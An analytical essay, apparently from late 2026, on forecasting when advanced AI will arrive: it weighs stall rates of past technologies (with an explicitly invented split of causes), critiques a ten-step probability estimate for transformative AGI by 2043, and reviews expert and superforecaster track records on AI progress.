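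A technology's field alone is a poor guide to whether it will arrive on time. Most of Kurzweil's virtual reality predictions failed, even though virtual reality, like AI, is a computer technology. So rather than put AI in this class and give it an 80% chance of arriving on time, it makes more sense to ask why each technology stalled and whether AI faces the same barrier.

Let $a$ be the number of past technologies that arrived and $f_i$ the number that stalled through cause $i$. Let $w_i$ be the probability that AI faces that barrier in a comparable form. The adjusted stall rate is then

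$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{a + \sum_i w_i f_i}$$

In the table below, only the 45 arrivals come from Albright's panel. The split among causes is invented, and every miss counts as a stall. The confident sorter is sure that costs, rules, infrastructure and demand can't stop AI, and gives each a $w$ of 0. The cautious sorter gives each 0.5.

| What happened to the technology | All cases | Confident sorter | Cautious sorter |
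|---|---|---|---|
| It arrived | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Unsolved science stopped it | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Costs did not fall | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety rules or licensing stopped it | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| It lacked infrastructure | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Too few people wanted it | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| A barrier that nobody foresaw stopped it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Stall rate** | **55%** | **36%** | **47%** |

Excluding past failures whose causes don't apply to AI lowers the failure rate, and in principle it should. The hyperloop failed partly because nobody could use any of it until someone had paid for a whole tube, which has little bearing on a product that people reach through their phones. But someone who is only half sure of each exclusion ends up with a rate not far below the original.

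The last cause in the table, unforeseen problems, is the hardest to deal with. The National Ignition Facility's fuel capsules performed worse than computer models had predicted, and NASA's planners did not expect technicians to spend weeks preparing each Shuttle for its next flight. AI may well have a problem that nobody has foreseen, so even someone confident about which past failures don't apply to AI has to count these cases when estimating the chance that it stalls.

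Sorting also invites special pleading, because anyone who wants a technology to succeed can find some way in which it differs from each of the failures. A supporter of the Picturephone in 1964 could have argued that the device worked, no law forbade it, the telephone network already existed, prices would fall with mass production, and crowds were lining up at the World's Fair to try it. Removing all five causes would have left a stall rate of 18%, all from unforeseen barriers.

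Still, people have sometimes named the right barrier in advance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, mention that Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be on sale by 2021, because of the many kinds of unusual situation on the road. That was correct, and for the correct reason. (Allyn-Feuer chose which predictions to mention, and admits that others turned out less well.)

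One safeguard is to rule out a past cause of failure for AI only when measurements justify it. High cost is the easiest to rule out, because the price of a given AI capability has been falling for years. Low demand is harder to rule out, since so many users use AI lightly. Unsolved science can't be ruled out until somebody builds advanced AI.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate each barrier to AI directly instead of using the record of past technologies. They wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, when Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They divide the route to transformative AGI into ten steps, give each a probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%.

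| Step, to be achieved by 2043 | Probability | Cause it belongs to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Unsolved science | Not achieved, but much closer |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | Unsolved science | Largely achieved where a computer can check the answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | Costs | The main assumption now looks doubtful |
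| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Unsolved science and costs | Open |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Infrastructure | Open, with construction under way |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | Safety rules | No law has stopped development |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Closest to safety rules | Open |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None of the five | Open |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | None of the five | Open |
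| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Closest to costs | Open |

None of the ten steps covers weak demand, and four of them (a delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and a depression) fit the five causes badly or not at all. Two sensible lists of the barriers to AI therefore differ, so both may have left something out.

The 0.4% estimate is low largely because of how the paper defines transformative AGI. It has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which the paper interprets as already being in use on a large scale. Advanced AI only has to do most cognitive work. Leaving out the steps for running costs, robots and mass production raises the combined probability to about 9%.

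The forecast also depends on its 2043 deadline. A war that delayed transformative AGI from 2042 to 2046 would count as a failure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that AGI of some kind is likely and that transformative AGI is much more likely after 2043, so their forecast is about timing rather than a permanent stall.

Later events have weakened the step about learning the most. It rested on the worry that people learn many skills from years of feedback, one attempt after another, and that AI would need new simulations or ways to practise in parallel. Reinforcement learning now lets models practise on huge numbers of problems at once, though mainly where a computer can check the answers. The worry remains for other skills, but even if a model took as long as a person to learn accountancy, it would have to learn only once, because the company could then copy it.

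The 16% for running costs is the lowest of the ten figures, and it rests on an estimate that the human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate was about $10^{15}$, at least 100,000 times lower. A system that needed $10^{15}$ operations a second could run on one H100 chip for about $2 an hour, while one that needed $10^{20}$ would cost $200,000 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that AI might need 10,000 times less computing than the brain, or 10,000 times more.

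The higher estimate has become harder to believe. A brain working at $10^{20}$ operations a second would perform $10^{26}$ in less than twelve days. Training most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year took fewer operations than that, and running a model for a day takes far less computing than training it. These models are not advanced AI, so the hardest work may still need much more. But they already do much expert work, which would be surprising if thinking took as much computing as the paper supposes.

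Raising the algorithm step to 90%, the learning step to 80% and the cost step to 60%, while leaving the rest unchanged, gives only a 4.5% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The last five steps, which cover regulation, a delay caused by AI, war, disease and economic depression, multiply to 38%. By these estimates, at least one of those obstacles would probably prevent transformative AGI by 2043 even if every technical and economic problem were sure to be solved. For advanced AI, the same changes raise the chance from 9% to 27%.

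### When barriers stand or fall together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is fair. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%, so a little too much pessimism at every step greatly lowers the final estimate.

The main objection concerns dependence. The probability that events $A_1$ to $A_n$ all happen is

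$$P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of one event given that all the earlier ones have happened. The formula is always correct. The danger is that people write down how likely each step seems today, and forget how different the world would be if the earlier steps had succeeded.

Suppose AI has to pass five barriers and has an 80% chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%. If AI passes either all of them or none, the chance is 80%. The true figure is probably in between. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that AI is an easy technology, with a 95% chance of passing each barrier, and a 30% chance that it is a hard one, with a 45% chance of passing each. AI still has an 80% chance of passing any single barrier, but its chance of passing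 all five is 55%. If it has passed the first four, its chance of passing the fifth is 94%.

AI has several links of this kind. Better models earn more money, which pays for chips and power stations. They also help to find algorithms that need less computing power. If AI could do nearly any job, investors would finance factories that look absurd today.

According to the paper, its estimates account for this by assuming that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the present one, and would already have very cheap and efficient chips. The paper also points out that dependence can work the other way, because governments would be more likely to regulate a technology that threatened most jobs, and a country that was falling behind might start a war. American voters' decision to restrict data centres in November supports this point,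 because they were reacting to AI's growth.

The 46% estimate for chips and power still seems too low to be fully conditional on the earlier steps. By that step, the paper assumes that software can do human-level work for less than $25 an hour and that cheap robots are on sale. Few products in history have been as profitable as these would be. Physical limits on construction could still prevent enough production by 2043, but a lack of money probably would not.

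Multiplying the probabilities is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks transformative AGI is likely by 2043 has to say which of the ten probabilities are too low. The dispute is then about the brain's computing power or the chance of war over Taiwan, which people can at least investigate.

### Sceptics who expect AI to arrive

People who disagree sharply about advanced AI may still agree that it will arrive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 participants with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned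 participants were all experts in the field. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
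| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics put the chance that powerful AI would arrive this century two percentage points higher than the other group did. The groups' estimates of when it would take over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart, so they disagreed mostly about pace and consequences.

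The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Some of them thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do great harm, and that many scattered tasks would still require people. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Eight weeks of discussion changed few minds, and the answer to one of the best test questions the participants could devise for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

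The 90% and 88% are poor estimates of what experts in general believe, because the sample was only twenty-two people and the organisers chose them for their views on risk. The 2100 date also leaves room for a long delay, so someone who expected AI to stall until the 2070s could still have given 90%.

### How short-run AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on questions that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares events with the predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in the institute's 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters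 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. A general warning that technology disappoints would therefore have improved their hydrogen forecasts but worsened their AI forecasts. This somewhat supports sorting cases by type, though a handful of questions can't establish a rule.

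The pattern has continued. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. A year later, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

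Software forecasts have gone out of date even faster. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, the same researcher's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) called the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that this length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, nearly elevenfold growth in a year, and that several models released after that were better than its author had expected.

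Specialists have brought their forecast dates forward as a result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its researchers moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. However, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) reports that forecasters generally pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025 and brought them forward again only in 2026.

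Nearly all these questions were about what AI can do on tests and well-defined tasks. The sceptics' date of 2450 depends much more on how quickly people and institutions give up control, and no forecast about that has come due. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. So the forecasters who were least surprised by AI's progress so far deserve little extra trust about the rest of the century.
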